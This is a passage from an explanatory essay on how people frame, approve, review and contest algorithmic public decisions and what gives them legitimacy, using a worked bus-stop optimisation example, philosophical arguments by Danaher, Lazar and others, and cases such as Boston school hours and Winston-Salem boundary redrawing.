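# Human involvement and legitimacy in algorithmic decision-making

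## What do people decide when an algorithm helps to make a public decision?

Public bodies use algorithms, step-by-step procedures that a computer can carry out, to set school timetables, divide budgets, allocate scarce places and judge individual cases. These decisions bind people who did not write the algorithm and often cannot check it. On 6 December 2017 the Boston School Committee voted unanimously for a policy on school hours. The new hours, which a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had helped to compute, came out the next day. NBC Boston reported that hours would change at 105 of the district's 125 schools. The superintendent withdrew the new hours in a letter sixteen days after the vote. *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, in the Dorchester Reporter, includes the full text of the letter.

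The software did the arithmetic, and committee members, district staff, researchers and families did the rest, at different times and with very different amounts of power.

### What an algorithm needs before it can run

In an invented example, a school bus runs along a straight road with four corners, A, B, C and D, each 300 metres from the next. Eight children live at A, two at B, one at C and six at D. Each stop adds two minutes to the run, and a child takes four minutes to walk from one corner to the next. Where should the bus stop?

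No computer can answer that as it stands, because nobody has settled what a good answer would be. The district must first supply an *objective*, the quantity that the algorithm is to make as large or as small as possible. Bus time alone is one candidate. If the district also cares how far children walk, it needs a *weight*, a number for how much one aim counts against another within the objective. Each plan then gets a score, and the lowest score wins:

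score = bus minutes + w × children's walking minutes

The district may add a *constraint*, a condition that every acceptable answer must meet. Suppose that no child may walk more than 300 metres. The algorithm also needs data, here the number of children at each corner and the two timings. Three plans are then worth comparing, because any other plan that meets the constraint involves more walking than the one of these three with the same number of stops.

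| Stops | Bus minutes | Walking minutes, all children | Score at w = 0.1 | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 4 | 12 | **5.2** | 7.6 | 11.2 |
| A, B and D | 6 | 4 | 6.4 | **7.2** | 8.4 |
| All four | 8 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | **8.0** |

The best plan has two stops if the weight on children's walking time is below 0.25 and three if it is between 0.25 and 0.5. It includes a stop for the single child at C only if the weight is above 0.5. A weight of 0.25 treats one minute of bus time as worth four minutes of a child's walking. Arithmetic can't determine the right weight, so whoever chooses it in effect decides whether the bus stops at C.

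The other ingredients matter as much. If the district removes the 300-metre limit and sets the weight at 0.02, the best plan is a single stop at B, and the six children at D walk 600 metres to it. If the school register misses the child at C, no weight, however large, produces a stop there. If the district never considers a second, smaller bus, the computed plan will not include one. *Framing* is people's choice of aims, constraints, weights, data and options before the computation starts. The *optimum* is the best answer to the problem as people framed it, which may not be the best answer for the families.

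Four corners allow only 15 combinations of stops, few enough to compare by hand, but forty allow more than a trillion. Because there are so many, districts use software, and the software often returns an *approximate solution*, which meets the constraints but may not be the best one possible.

### Optimisers, fixed rules and predictive models

The bus-stop program is an *optimiser*, which searches possible plans for one with a good score. Other public algorithms do not search. A *fixed rule* turns votes or points into an outcome, as when a housing office ranks applicants by points. In participatory budgeting, where residents propose and vote on projects for public money, the usual rule is to fund projects in order of votes while the money lasts. A *predictive model* estimates something about a person from records of other people. One example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a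 Pennsylvania county has used since August 2016. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), the tool scores a family's risk of child maltreatment when someone calls the county's child welfare hotline.

What an affected person can check depends on this difference. A voter can recount the votes. A parent can measure the walk to the new stop to check whether the plan breaks a constraint, but can hardly tell whether a better plan exists among the trillion. A family's high risk score is a forecast, and nobody can know on the day of the call whether it is right.

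Some systems fit more than one of these types. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes a research design in which a program learns by trial and reward how to handle each incoming complaint about buildings in New York. The program has explicit objectives, like an optimiser, and sorts individual cases, like a predictive model.

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, classify systems by whether people wrote the decision rules or the system learned them from data, and by whether people can read the resulting rules. They do not treat hand-written rules as safe. Thousands of intersecting rules can be too complex for a person to follow, and a readable rule can still discriminate when applied to real records. For example, a rule that refuses benefits after more than six months of unemployment may exclude women who took maternity leave.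 They also found that 31% of the public administration papers they sampled used one type of system to motivate the work but studied another, and that 41% drew conclusions more general than the system supported, although findings about risk scores, for instance, may have little bearing on timetabling systems.

### Four points at which people act

People can frame the problem, approve the answer, review single cases and contest the result. Different people usually do each.

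Officials and the experts they hire do most of the framing. In the municipality that *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) studied, a "product owner" on the city staff commissions a system called Avola, manages its development and sees it as a way to carry out municipal policy. Other staff assess its risks and keep the city's register of algorithms, while civil society organisations speak for citizens from outside, through policy advocacy and public campaigns. *The urban right to AI* (2026) finds the same division across the literature on participation: expert institutions define the problem, select the metrics and control updates, while the public gives feedback but has no right to decide.

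Staff and tenants influenced how the problem was framed in the New York design, by the researchers' own account. Staff who take in building complaints distinguished between classifying a complaint now, batching it and escalating it, and the researchers built the program's available actions around that distinction. Tenant groups in the South Bronx and Central Brooklyn objected that the city acknowledged complaints without visible follow-up, and their views helped to add the retention of housing units as an explicit objective. However, this was a design on paper, and a new objective can have almost no effect if its weight is low enough.

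*Approval* is the act by which people or their representatives adopt, change or refuse a computed answer. A school committee, a city council or the voters may hold this power, though something as small as a bus stop may need only an official's signature. What they approve varies. Boston's school committee voted for a policy, and *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, an article from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, reports that this policy lists measurable objectives for future timetables. A body that votes on objectives takes part in the framing, but a body that votes on a finished plan may never see which objectives produced it.

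The official who reviews an algorithm's output in individual cases before it takes effect is often called the *human in the loop*. In Allegheny County, hotline workers see the algorithm's score and decide whether to screen the family in for investigation. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* summarises an analysis by Cheng and colleagues, which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in screen-in rates between Black and white children. The workers reduced it to 9% by assessing each family's situation as a whole and adjusting for the model's known limitations.

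Case review can do a lot of good, but it can miss harm to a group. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) notes that a welfare system may let people contest every decision and still disadvantage a group in a way that shows only in the aggregate. The six-month rule is an example. An official who reviews one refusal sees a correct application of the rule, and only someone who counts refusals by sex sees the problem. The remedy is then to change the framing. Plans are hard to review case by case for a different reason. An official who adds a stop for the child at C lengthens the ride for everyone already on the bus.

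The people affected by a decision have to contest it themselves, with whatever help they can find from lawyers, unions or advocacy groups. The formal process starts with an explanation, followed by a review and then an appeal. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls for a "credible second look", with accessible challenges, an impartial reviewer and remedies that can correct the rule as well as the outcome. Existing instruments often provide only part of this. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a study which found that the Canadian government's AI register provided visibility but no way to contest decisions. It also notes that New York City's bias audit regime secured procedural compliance but left other mechanisms to repair any harm. Where no formal route exists, people contest decisions at public meetings and in the press.

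All four points recur whenever someone updates the system. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) therefore proposes that cities treat maintenance as a time when values enter the system again, set checkpoints for it, and give someone the authority to pause the system. Its scheme links project teams, residents' panels, council committees, a public complaint route and independent appeals.

### Legitimacy, perceived legitimacy and influence

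If the district sets the weight at 0.3, the bus stops at A, B and D, and the child at C walks. The plan's having the lowest score gives that child's parents a reason to go along with it only if they have some reason to accept the score.

*Legitimacy* is the quality that gives a body the right to make decisions that bind others. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) holds that arguments for legitimacy must establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions, even those that go against one's own preferences. *Perceived legitimacy* is the degree to which people regard a decision or procedure as legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) makes the same distinction, between a normative concept, which concerns whether power is justified, and a descriptive one, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber and concerns what people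 believe about authority.

A decision can have legitimacy without perceived legitimacy, or the reverse. A popular official with no authority to redraw bus stops could do so with broad public approval, while a school board with that authority could face strong opposition for doing the same. Writers do not always distinguish the two terms. Abiri uses "legitimacy" for the public's belief, so his main claim, that good performance does not guarantee acceptance, is about perceived legitimacy.

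Perceived legitimacy is also hard to measure. Scharpf (2007) warns in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy* that the beliefs people profess in surveys are only loosely connected to what they do, and that people may comply because they fear sanctions. The parents at C may send their child to the stop at B every morning only because there is no other way to get to school.

People have influence when what they do at one of the four points can change the framing, the answer or the treatment of a case. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation ranks forms of involvement by how much power they give people, and *Between Niti and Nyaya* places most participatory AI projects on the rungs for informing and consulting. Boston's school committee said that it had taken account of more than 16,000 responses from staff and the community over 18 months, but that figure does not show what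 any of them changed.

### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists sort the grounds for a body's right to decide by stages of the process. Scharpf began from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government "by the people" and "for the people". *Input legitimacy* comes from "by the people" and requires binding decisions to originate in the preferences of the people they bind. The school board has it if the families on the road elected its members and the 300-metre limit was an issue in the election. *Output legitimacy* comes from "for the people" and requires decisions to serve the common interest and solve problems that people cannot solve alone, through the market or by voluntary cooperation. The bus plan has it if the children arrive safely and on time, at a cost the district can afford.

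What happens inside government comes between the two. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, named this *throughput legitimacy* and described it as governing "with the people". It depends on how efficient, accountable and transparent the process is, and on whether organised groups have access to it. The district earns it by publishing the weight, naming the official responsible for it and hearing from the parents' association before the plan is final.

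These grounds can conflict. Scharpf observes that decisions by consensus have strong input legitimacy but may prevent any effective solution when people want different things. If every family on the road had a veto, the bus would probably keep stopping at all four corners. Majority rule gets more done, but it needs limits to protect the minority, and Scharpf counts that protection as part of governing for the people. In the bus case, the walking limit protects the minority because it applies whatever weight the majority prefers.

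One ground also cannot simply replace another. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that a good process cannot make up for flawed input or output, but a bad process can damage both. A district could hold very good hearings on a plan based on a faulty register, and the child at C would still have no stop. If the district kept the weight secret, parents would have good reason to distrust even a sound plan from an elected board.

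Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022), in *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, conclude that algorithms in government threaten all three kinds of legitimacy and that no single remedy is enough, so they call for a mixture that includes legal structures, civic participation and closer monitoring of the systems in use. Participation has the most effect while the problem is being framed, when the public can still change a weight or add an aim. Legal structures give people who contest a result somewhere to take their complaint. Monitoring would reveal the pattern in the six-month rule that reviewers could not see by looking at single refusals.

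## Why must people bound by a decision be able to understand and accept it?

The parents of the child at corner C have to live with a plan that gives their child no stop. The district could explain three things to them. The first is the rule. The program adds the bus minutes to 0.3 times the children's walking minutes, rules out any plan that makes a child walk more than 300 metres, and picks the plan with the lowest score. The second is why the district chose that rule, including why it set the weight at 0.3 and not 0.6. The third is why the rule left out C. A stop there would add two minutes to the run and save four minutes of walking. At a weight of 0.3, those four minutes count for only 1.2, so the score would rise from 7.2 to 8.0.

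People can have one of these without the others. The parents might learn only that the bus would stop at C if two children lived there. Computer scientists call this a *counterfactual explanation*, because it describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. It is correct, but the parents still would not know the weight or why anyone chose it. Philosophers who argue that public decisions must be understandable do not all mean the same kind of explanation.

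### Danaher's argument against opaque government

Danaher (2016) makes one of the best-known of these arguments in *The Threat of Algocracy*. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so limit what people inside and outside the system can do. One small example is a tax office that audits whoever its software picks out. Danaher is concerned that people cannot follow how such systems work, and sets aside the familiar worry that they gather personal data without consent.

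Danaher builds on the philosopher David Estlund's argument against *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable. Suppose that political decisions can be better or worse by a standard independent of the procedure that produced them. In any society, some people will be better than others at recognising the better decisions. If good outcomes make a procedure legitimate, it seems to follow that those people should have all or most of the power. As Danaher presents him, Estlund rejects that conclusion because a government must be able to justify its procedures to the people who live under them, with reasons they can obtain and understand. The knowledgeable may fail to do this, either because they cannot put their reasons into words or because the public cannot follow them.

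Estlund had in mind a stable class of superior citizens. Danaher drops that feature. A group may know best on one matter for a short time, and he thinks the same danger arises whenever a society hands over decisions on the ground that someone knows best. The favoured expert can then be a piece of software. His own argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and to comprehend them.
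2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits the scope for participation and comprehension.
3. Therefore, reliance on such systems is a threat to legitimate decision-making.

The opening premise rests on a mixed view of legitimacy, in which both a procedure's results and its treatment of people count. Danaher argues that if only results counted, cruel questioning of witnesses could be legitimate whenever it made verdicts more accurate. If only treatment counted, a respectful process would be legitimate even if it clearly led to bad decisions.

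He gives several reasons for the other premise. Companies guard their software as a trade secret, and agencies fear that people who know how a system works will game it. Machine-learning programs, which derive their own rules from data, often leave even their programmers unable to explain an output. New algorithms are also built on older ones by other teams, so no single person may understand the whole. These reasons apply much better to a predictive risk score than to the bus program. The bus rule can be stated in a sentence, but the parents cannot easily check whether the software missed a better plan.

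Danaher considers a program that looks for tax evaders. He argues that to respect citizens as moral equals, the state must let them scrutinise the factors the program uses, though not every detail of its workings. Knowing that it picks out the people most likely to be evading tax is not enough. He does not think experts can do the scrutinising for everyone, because citizens and courts would then defer to the experts, which is the epistocracy that Estlund opposed. He has a similar doubt about giving each citizen a personal AI assistant to interpret official systems, since most people would depend on someone else to build it.

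Danaher concludes only that algorithms threaten legitimacy. He accepts that they can find tax evasion that an understaffed office would miss, and that careful design might make them less biased than officials. He therefore treats lost comprehension as a drawback to weigh against such gains. The stronger claim that incomprehensible decisions have no legitimacy at all is easier to refute.

### Lazar's publicity requirement

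Danaher says fairly little about why comprehension is part of legitimacy. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, gives a fuller answer that starts from power. He defines power as the ability of some people to shape the prospects, options and attitudes of others who cannot do the same in return. Such power is in tension with freedom, because it lets some people restrict what others can do, and with equality, because it places some people above others.

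Computer systems can increase and concentrate this power. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a secret program that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending when they decide on detention before trial. Previously, people could influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once only through legislation or the courts. The head of the company that makes COMPAS can do so by telling its engineers which definition of fairness to adopt.

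Because power has this drawback, Lazar argues, a good purpose is not normally enough to justify it. The powerful must also use it in the right way, which he calls procedural legitimacy. They must stay within set limits, follow clear rules that people know in advance, treat like cases alike, and face challenge and removal if they fail. They must also have what he calls proper authority, which means that the community has authorised them, typically by democratic means. Legitimacy in the wider sense of a right to decide includes both. An overwhelmingly important goal can sometimes override these standards, but Lazar thinks there is always some reason to meet them.

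Lazar next defends the *publicity requirement*, the demand that members of a community be able to find out whether the power exercised over them meets these standards. He argues that people cannot hold officials to rules if they cannot tell whether the officials follow them. He also argues that people do not enjoy equal relations with others if they cannot tell whether those others treat them as equals, even if the treatment is correct. Finally, he compares authorisation to consent, which counts for little if people do not know what they are agreeing to or cannot tell when to withdraw it.

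Lazar illustrates the point about authorisation with a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret computer lottery and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a resident to pick up litter that the resident did not drop. The constable may be genuine but cannot prove it. He concludes that the town has tried and failed to give its constables authority.

The example works better for some secrets than for others, since a constable with a badge could prove the appointment and still use a secret formula to choose whom to stop. To object to the secret formula, Lazar needs his claims about equality and a further claim about self-determination. He imagines a person who makes every decision on an astrologer's advice and does well by luck. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. He thinks a community is also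 less self-determining when its officials act in its name for reasons it cannot know.

Officials who govern with opaque systems must show which rules the system applies and whether anyone altered those rules to suit the software. They must also show what data it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed a decision. Finally, they need a record of who made which choices and who authorised them. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent out thousands of wrongful demands for the repayment of benefits. According to Lazar, an explanation of its decisions revealed an income-averaging rule that it should not have applied. Discovering this required knowledge of the rule and the law, not of any individual calculation.

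Lazar argues that officials owe explanations of their decisions mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person affected. They need not explain every case, but they must be able to explain any case if asked. Their explanations must be good enough for a reasonably competent citizen. Where secrecy is essential, as with a military system, they can explain their decisions privately to elected representatives.

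### The rule, the reasons and the result

Danaher's argument requires that people have access to the rule, or at least the factors in it, and to the reasons for it, because Estlund's test concerns whether a government can justify its procedures in terms that people understand. The argument does not require that each person get an explanation of their own result. Lazar's argument also requires access to the rule and the reasons. He adds access to results, mainly as evidence of whether the rule treats like cases alike. If two applicants differ only in race and get different answers, the rule does not treat like cases alike.

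Someone who wants to appeal has a more direct need to know the reasons for a particular result, and some laws recognise this need as a right to an explanation. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers who rely on opaque systems sometimes breach a duty of consideration to the people they make decisions about. A general report to parliament would hardly fulfil that duty.

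Explanations of results can be harmful on their own. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk (2025) imagines a child welfare system, such as Allegheny County's, that offers parents counterfactual explanations. It might advise them to get mental health treatment or move house if they wanted to keep their child. Parents would have little choice but to comply, and they could not question the connection between the advice and the child's safety. The explanations would help them get what they wanted, but would also give the state more control over how they lived.

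Pamuk thinks publishing the details of the model has a different drawback. Few citizens can interpret them, so the public comes to depend on experts, who often work for the companies that build the systems. She asks officials to justify their choice of what to optimise, how they trained the system to do it, and its effects on different groups. These are mostly matters of framing, and they are easier to explain plainly than a model's calculations. The Boston families who objected to new school hours could dispute the goals of the search without knowing how it worked.

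### Accuracy and popularity do not confer a right to decide

An algorithm could satisfy all these demands for explanation and still be controlled by people who should not control it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that writers on automated decisions often overlook this possibility because they confuse legitimacy with other things.

Legitimacy differs from public acceptance, although many social scientists use the word to mean perceived legitimacy. Someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate is criticizing the practice, not describing public opinion. People can also be wrong about whether an institution is legitimate. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect such errors to be especially common with automated systems, because people stop questioning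 institutions they deal with daily, software seems objective, and much of it is proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect it.

The other confusion is between legitimacy and the merits of the decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt borrow Lazar's distinction between who holds power, how they use it and for what ends. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how power is used, but Stone and Mittelstadt reserve the word "legitimacy" for the question of who holds it. Lazar uses the word more broadly, to cover how officials use power as well. Stone and Mittelstadt criticise, among others, Calo and Citron, who argue that agencies lose legitimacy when officials do not understand their own software and make mistakes with it. On that view, an agency with expert staff and accurate software would seem to be legitimate, whoever had given it the power.

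Stone and Mittelstadt argue that automation needs fresh legitimacy when it gives power to someone new or substantially changes an existing power, as when a software company's choices begin to influence a judge's decision on bail. An employer with a lawful power to hire, by contrast, may already have all the legitimacy it needs to screen applicants by computer. Stone and Mittelstadt test three theories of how new or changed power could become legitimate.

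Consent would reconcile power with freedom, since people who agree to a restriction still direct their own lives. But consent must be informed and voluntary. People often do not know that an automated system is judging them, and many could not understand it if they did. They also seldom have a real alternative. A defendant cannot choose a court that does not use risk scores, and the nearest school without algorithmic admissions may be too far away. Poorer people have the fewest alternatives, so relying on consent would leave them most exposed to illegitimate systems. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can work, at best, only for low-stakes systems.

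Under the philosopher John Rawls's theory of *public reason*, the basic terms of political life must rest on reasons that no reasonable citizen would reject, not on one religion or philosophy. In a 2018 article on algorithmic accountability, Reuben Binns proposed public reason as a standard for algorithms. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that Rawls designed it for constitutional questions, such as equal voting rights, on which broad agreement is possible. Automated decisions raise narrower questions, such as how many harmless people a court may detain in order to miss fewer who would reoffend. Reasonable people will disagree about the number, and shared principles do not settle it. The theory may still help where a system has become part of society's basic structure, or where the people the system affects hold similar values.

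Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about *democratic authorisation*, which does not require agreement. It gives everyone equal influence over who rules and on what terms, which answers the objection that some people are ruling others. Voters need not settle technical details. A legislature can license insurers and forbid them to discriminate without setting each premium, and it could authorise automated systems in the same way. Real democracies fall short of equal influence because wealthy people have more of it, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree. They also warn that democratic authorisation does not guarantee fair outcomes.

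Their division of labour is less secure for algorithms than for insurance. In the bus example, a council could authorise a plan that "balances cost and walking distance" and leave the rest to experts. The relative weight of the two would look like a technical detail, but it determines whether the bus stops at C. A council that doesn't know this doesn't know what it has authorised, which is the defect Lazar finds in uninformed consent. His requirement and theirs therefore support each other, because authorisation settles who may decide and publicity lets people see what they have authorised.

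### Ordinary government is hard to understand too

Requiring that people understand decisions may hold government by algorithm to a standard that government by people has never met. *Legitimacy and automated decisions* (Chomanski, 2022) argues this from research on voters. Learning about policy takes time, and a single vote almost never changes the outcome, so it is rational for most people to remain ignorant. They have even less reason to learn about a system they never expect to deal with, as most voters never expect to deal with child protection services. If voters do not understand how government works now, they may lose little when it adopts an algorithm they do not understand either.

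Chomanski would replace the claim that incomprehensible decisions have no legitimacy with a weaker one, that incomprehensibility is a reason to think they have less. He also argues that understanding must be affordable. He imagines a city that holds its required public consultation in a place that can be reached only by helicopter. The poor are allowed to attend, but most of them cannot get there. An algorithm that anyone could understand after a costly technical education is likewise public only in principle, and the poor are often the people whom such systems judge.

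Chomanski defends using algorithms by comparing them with real officials. He pictures a queen who judges criminal trials and can be swayed by hunger, bias and the wish to please her nobles. She takes on an adviser who never explains her opinions, and trustworthy auditors find that the queen's verdicts become more accurate. The auditors later find that the adviser alone is more accurate than the pair, so the queen defers to her whenever they disagree. Chomanski thinks we should welcome each change. Human explanations are not always genuine anyway. In one study he cites, judges listed many considerations behind their bail decisions, but analysis showed that they had mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

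Lazar's account supports two replies. The first is that publicity requires that a competent citizen be able to find out, even if most never try. A journalist, an opposition politician or a tenants' group can use a published rule on behalf of people who have never read it. Danaher would worry about this dependence on others, but it differs from a situation in which nobody can check. The second is that institutions can explain themselves even if individual minds are obscure. A court can show which evidence it admitted, which procedure it followed and whether it treated similar defendants alike.

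The story of the queen also depends on its auditors, who are trustworthy, can establish who was really guilty, and report what they find. Their reports make a good deal about the system as a whole public, even though individual verdicts come without reasons. The comparison fails where there is no independent fact to check against. Auditors could test whether the register of bus passengers is correct, but not whether 0.3 is the correct weight.

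### Whose duties does opacity breach?

Volkov (2025) raises a different objection in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, arguing that opaque government loses legitimacy only because the opacity leads to violations of obligations and of the public's rights. For example, if a minister hides the reasons for a decision, citizens may lose the chance to contest it. But Volkov argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these constraints in the relevant sense. The usual standards of legitimacy therefore apply to them with less force, and opponents of algocracy need a new argument.

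This difficulty would be serious for an algorithm that governed by itself. It is much less serious for a school district or a county, where the officials who choose the system, the companies that design it and the staff who act on its output can all have duties. Grant and colleagues place the duty of consideration on the people who use the system, and Stone and Mittelstadt apply their standard to anyone who can make significant decisions about a system's design or use. Volkov's point does mean that critics have to identify who failed to do what for whom, as well as showing that a model is opaque. Critics of Robodebt can do this easily. But a district that publishes its weights, limits and final plan might not breach any duty, even if nobody can follow its route-finding software.

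### Are good results enough?

Some philosophers hold that the right to exercise power comes from using it well. On this view, if an opaque system finds more tax evaders or protects more children, the people who bear its mistakes may have a complaint about accuracy, but nobody has a further complaint about legitimacy. A medical analogy makes this view attractive, since most patients would prefer a treatment that works better for unknown reasons to a worse one that doctors can explain.

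Lazar answers that medicine has safeguards government often lacks. Trials can show that a treatment works, the doctor's interests usually match the patient's, and patients have good grounds for trust. Public systems often predict human behaviour in settings where no trial is possible, or where the intervention changes the outcome being predicted. He adds that people would have a reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

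Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of an excellent investor with a reckless friend. The investor would manage the friend's money better but is not entitled to take it over, so competence alone does not create a right to decide. The example is a weaker guide to public decisions, because the friend already has a right to manage the money, while no family has a right to place the bus stops for everyone. Someone must decide for all the families, and it is sensible to look for competence in that person. The objection still stands as a claim about equality, that the families should have a say in who decides and on what terms.

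Good results can justify an action without making the body that takes it legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt mention apartheid South Africa, where it was right to enforce the laws against murder even though the regime had no right to rule. Similarly, an emergency might justify using an unauthorised algorithm for a time, but the body using it would still lack the right to go on deciding.

### What acceptance can show

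Estlund's test, like Rawls's, is whether a decision is acceptable, meaning that officials could justify it to people with reasons those people could accept. This differs from whether people have in fact accepted it. They may accept an illegitimate decision because they do not know that a company made it, because the software looks neutral, or because they have no choice. Surveys of perceived legitimacy cannot by themselves distinguish such acceptance from well-founded approval.

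Acceptance is some evidence of legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt regard public belief as a rough guide to legitimacy, and it is a better guide when people know who decided, by what rule and for what reasons. Acceptance also matters in practice, because a system that the public refuses to support is hard to keep running, and campaigners can use this to force changes.

Rejection is just as hard to interpret. When the British government cancelled school-leaving exams in the Covid-19 pandemic, its exam regulator used an algorithm to predict A-level grades, on which university places depend. The algorithm drew on each school's past results and the ranking of students within the school. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Pamuk points out that the system met Lazar's standards. The education secretary had authorised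 it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. Officials also explained that it was meant to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with past averages.

The explanation helped people trace the pattern of losses to the government's choices, but it did not win them over. After protests, the head of the regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. Pamuk concludes that legal and procedural standards are too narrow, because the public judged the system by a political idea of fairness between state and private schools. Lazar's theory allows another reading, that the government had the right to decide but decided badly. It is not always clear from a protest whether people deny a body's right to decide or only condemn how it used that right.

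## Who decides what the algorithm should aim at?

The British exam regulator aimed to keep A-level grades in line with past averages. It could have aimed instead to give as many students as possible the grades their teachers expected, and officials could not have used a computer to determine which aim was better.

### Three reasonable rules, three different winners

Suppose a rehabilitation clinic has one free place and three applicants. Staff predict each applicant's health, on a scale from 0 to 10, without the place and with it.

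| Applicant | Without the place | With the place | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Cara | 8 | 10 | 2 |

Ana gets the place if the clinic helps the person in greatest need, Cara gets it if the clinic aims for the best final result, and Ben gets it if the clinic aims for the largest improvement. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, takes these three principles from the political theorist Jon Elster, who studied how institutions hand out scarce goods. Homelessness services in most of the United States put the most vulnerable first, some elite public schools choose the pupils likely to finish strongest, and battlefield medics treat the wounded who will gain most from treatment. Other institutions use queues, lotteries or quotas. Das doubts that any one principle is best everywhere.

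He also points out that computer scientists have mostly borrowed their objectives from economics, where the usual aim is the largest total welfare. Ben would get the place under that aim. But people who run transplant systems often put sicker patients first, even where healthier patients would gain more from an early transplant, because a society is worse to live in when people fear being abandoned. A programmer who picks the standard objective without asking anyone is therefore taking a side in this disagreement.

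Asking more people does not guarantee a better choice. In the 1960s, a Seattle committee that became known as the "God committee" decided which patients would receive dialysis. Das quotes the judgement that its members relied heavily on social worth, particularly economic status, so that their own biases determined who was treated.

### Asking people for a weight

Once a public body has settled its aims, it still needs weights for them, and few people have such numbers in mind. A parent on the four-corner bus road might say that a minute of bus time matters more to her than a minute of walking. Because she hasn't said how much more, every weight in the bus table, from 0.1 to 0.6, fits her answer, and those weights lead to three different plans.

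The district could show her finished plans instead. If she prefers stops at A, B and D to stops at A and D only, her weight on walking must be above 0.25. If she also prefers them to stopping at all four corners, it must be below 0.5. These two easy choices place her weight between 0.25 and 0.5 without her having to name a number. People contradict themselves over a long series of such choices, so a method that learns weights from comparisons has to allow for mistakes.

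A group can also set the number together. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a way to share out a public budget in which participants decide together, before the rule runs, how much weight it gives to individual votes and how much to values they have agreed on. Afterwards, each participant gets a receipt showing how the rule spent their part of the money.

All these methods start from a list of aims that someone else has usually drawn up. If the parent's real worry is a dangerous crossing near B, choosing between plans described only by bus minutes and walking minutes will not reveal it.

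### Survey weights in Winston-Salem

In Forsyth County, North Carolina, nobody had thoroughly redrawn the boundaries that determine which school each address belongs to for about 30 years. In October 2023, Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools (WS/FCS) won a planning grant of nearly $1 million from the federal Fostering Diverse Schools programme to redraw them. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (Guan, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that drew the new maps, which covered 67 schools and more than 50,000 students. Two district officials co-wrote the paper, so this is an account by people with a stake in the project.

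The software divides the county into about 1,500 small areas and assigns each to an elementary, a middle and a high school. It searches for the lowest total of four quantities:

- students' driving distance, compared with their present drive
- socioeconomic imbalance, or how far a school's share of students from poorer areas departs from the district's share
- the number of different routes by which students move from one school to the next, since more routes mean more separated classmates
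- the raggedness of the boundaries

Constraints limit how much longer any student's drive can become, keep each school's enrollment within a range, and prevent the software from splitting connected zones.

Between April and December 2024, more than 10,000 people took part in the consultation, and over 8,400 of them answered a survey. One question asked them to rank six factors in deciding which school a student should attend: closeness to home, social and economic diversity, moving up with the same classmates, a school neither overcrowded nor under-enrolled, the school's academic performance grade, and its special programmes and activities. The team used the first three in this list to set weights. For each school, a factor's weight is the share of respondents connected with that school who ranked that factor highest of the three.

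Turnout was uneven. White, Black and Hispanic students each make up about a third of the district, but more than half of the responses came from people who reported that they were white. The team therefore weighted each racial group by its share of the school's students:

weight on an aim = sum over groups of (group's share of students × share of the group's respondents who put that aim first)

In a hypothetical school, half of the students are Black but only 30% of respondents are. 40% of Black respondents and 70% of the others put distance first.

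Uncorrected: 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.61

Corrected: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.55

The correction counts each Black respondent as 1.67 people and each non-Black respondent as 0.71. It assumes that the Black parents who answered think like those who did not. If Black parents with free evenings were the most likely to answer, the correction gives their views more weight and still misses the views of those without free evenings. The team corrected by race because it had no figures on family income, although the project was about income and class more than race.

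A weight of 0.55 on distance also does not determine how much extra distance a gain in integration is worth. The four quantities come in different units, so the team ran the software once for each aim alone, measured how much that aim could improve, and treated those improvements as equal. For example, if a map drawn only for distance could shorten drives by 10% at the average school, and a map drawn only for integration could bring the average school 5 percentage points closer to the district's mix, this rescaling counts a 10% shorter drive as worth 5 points of integration. The survey weights then adjust that rate up or down. Nobody asked the 8,400 respondents about the rate. The team needed some common scale, but its method shows how a technical step can include a choice of values.

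### What the survey left out, and what it changed

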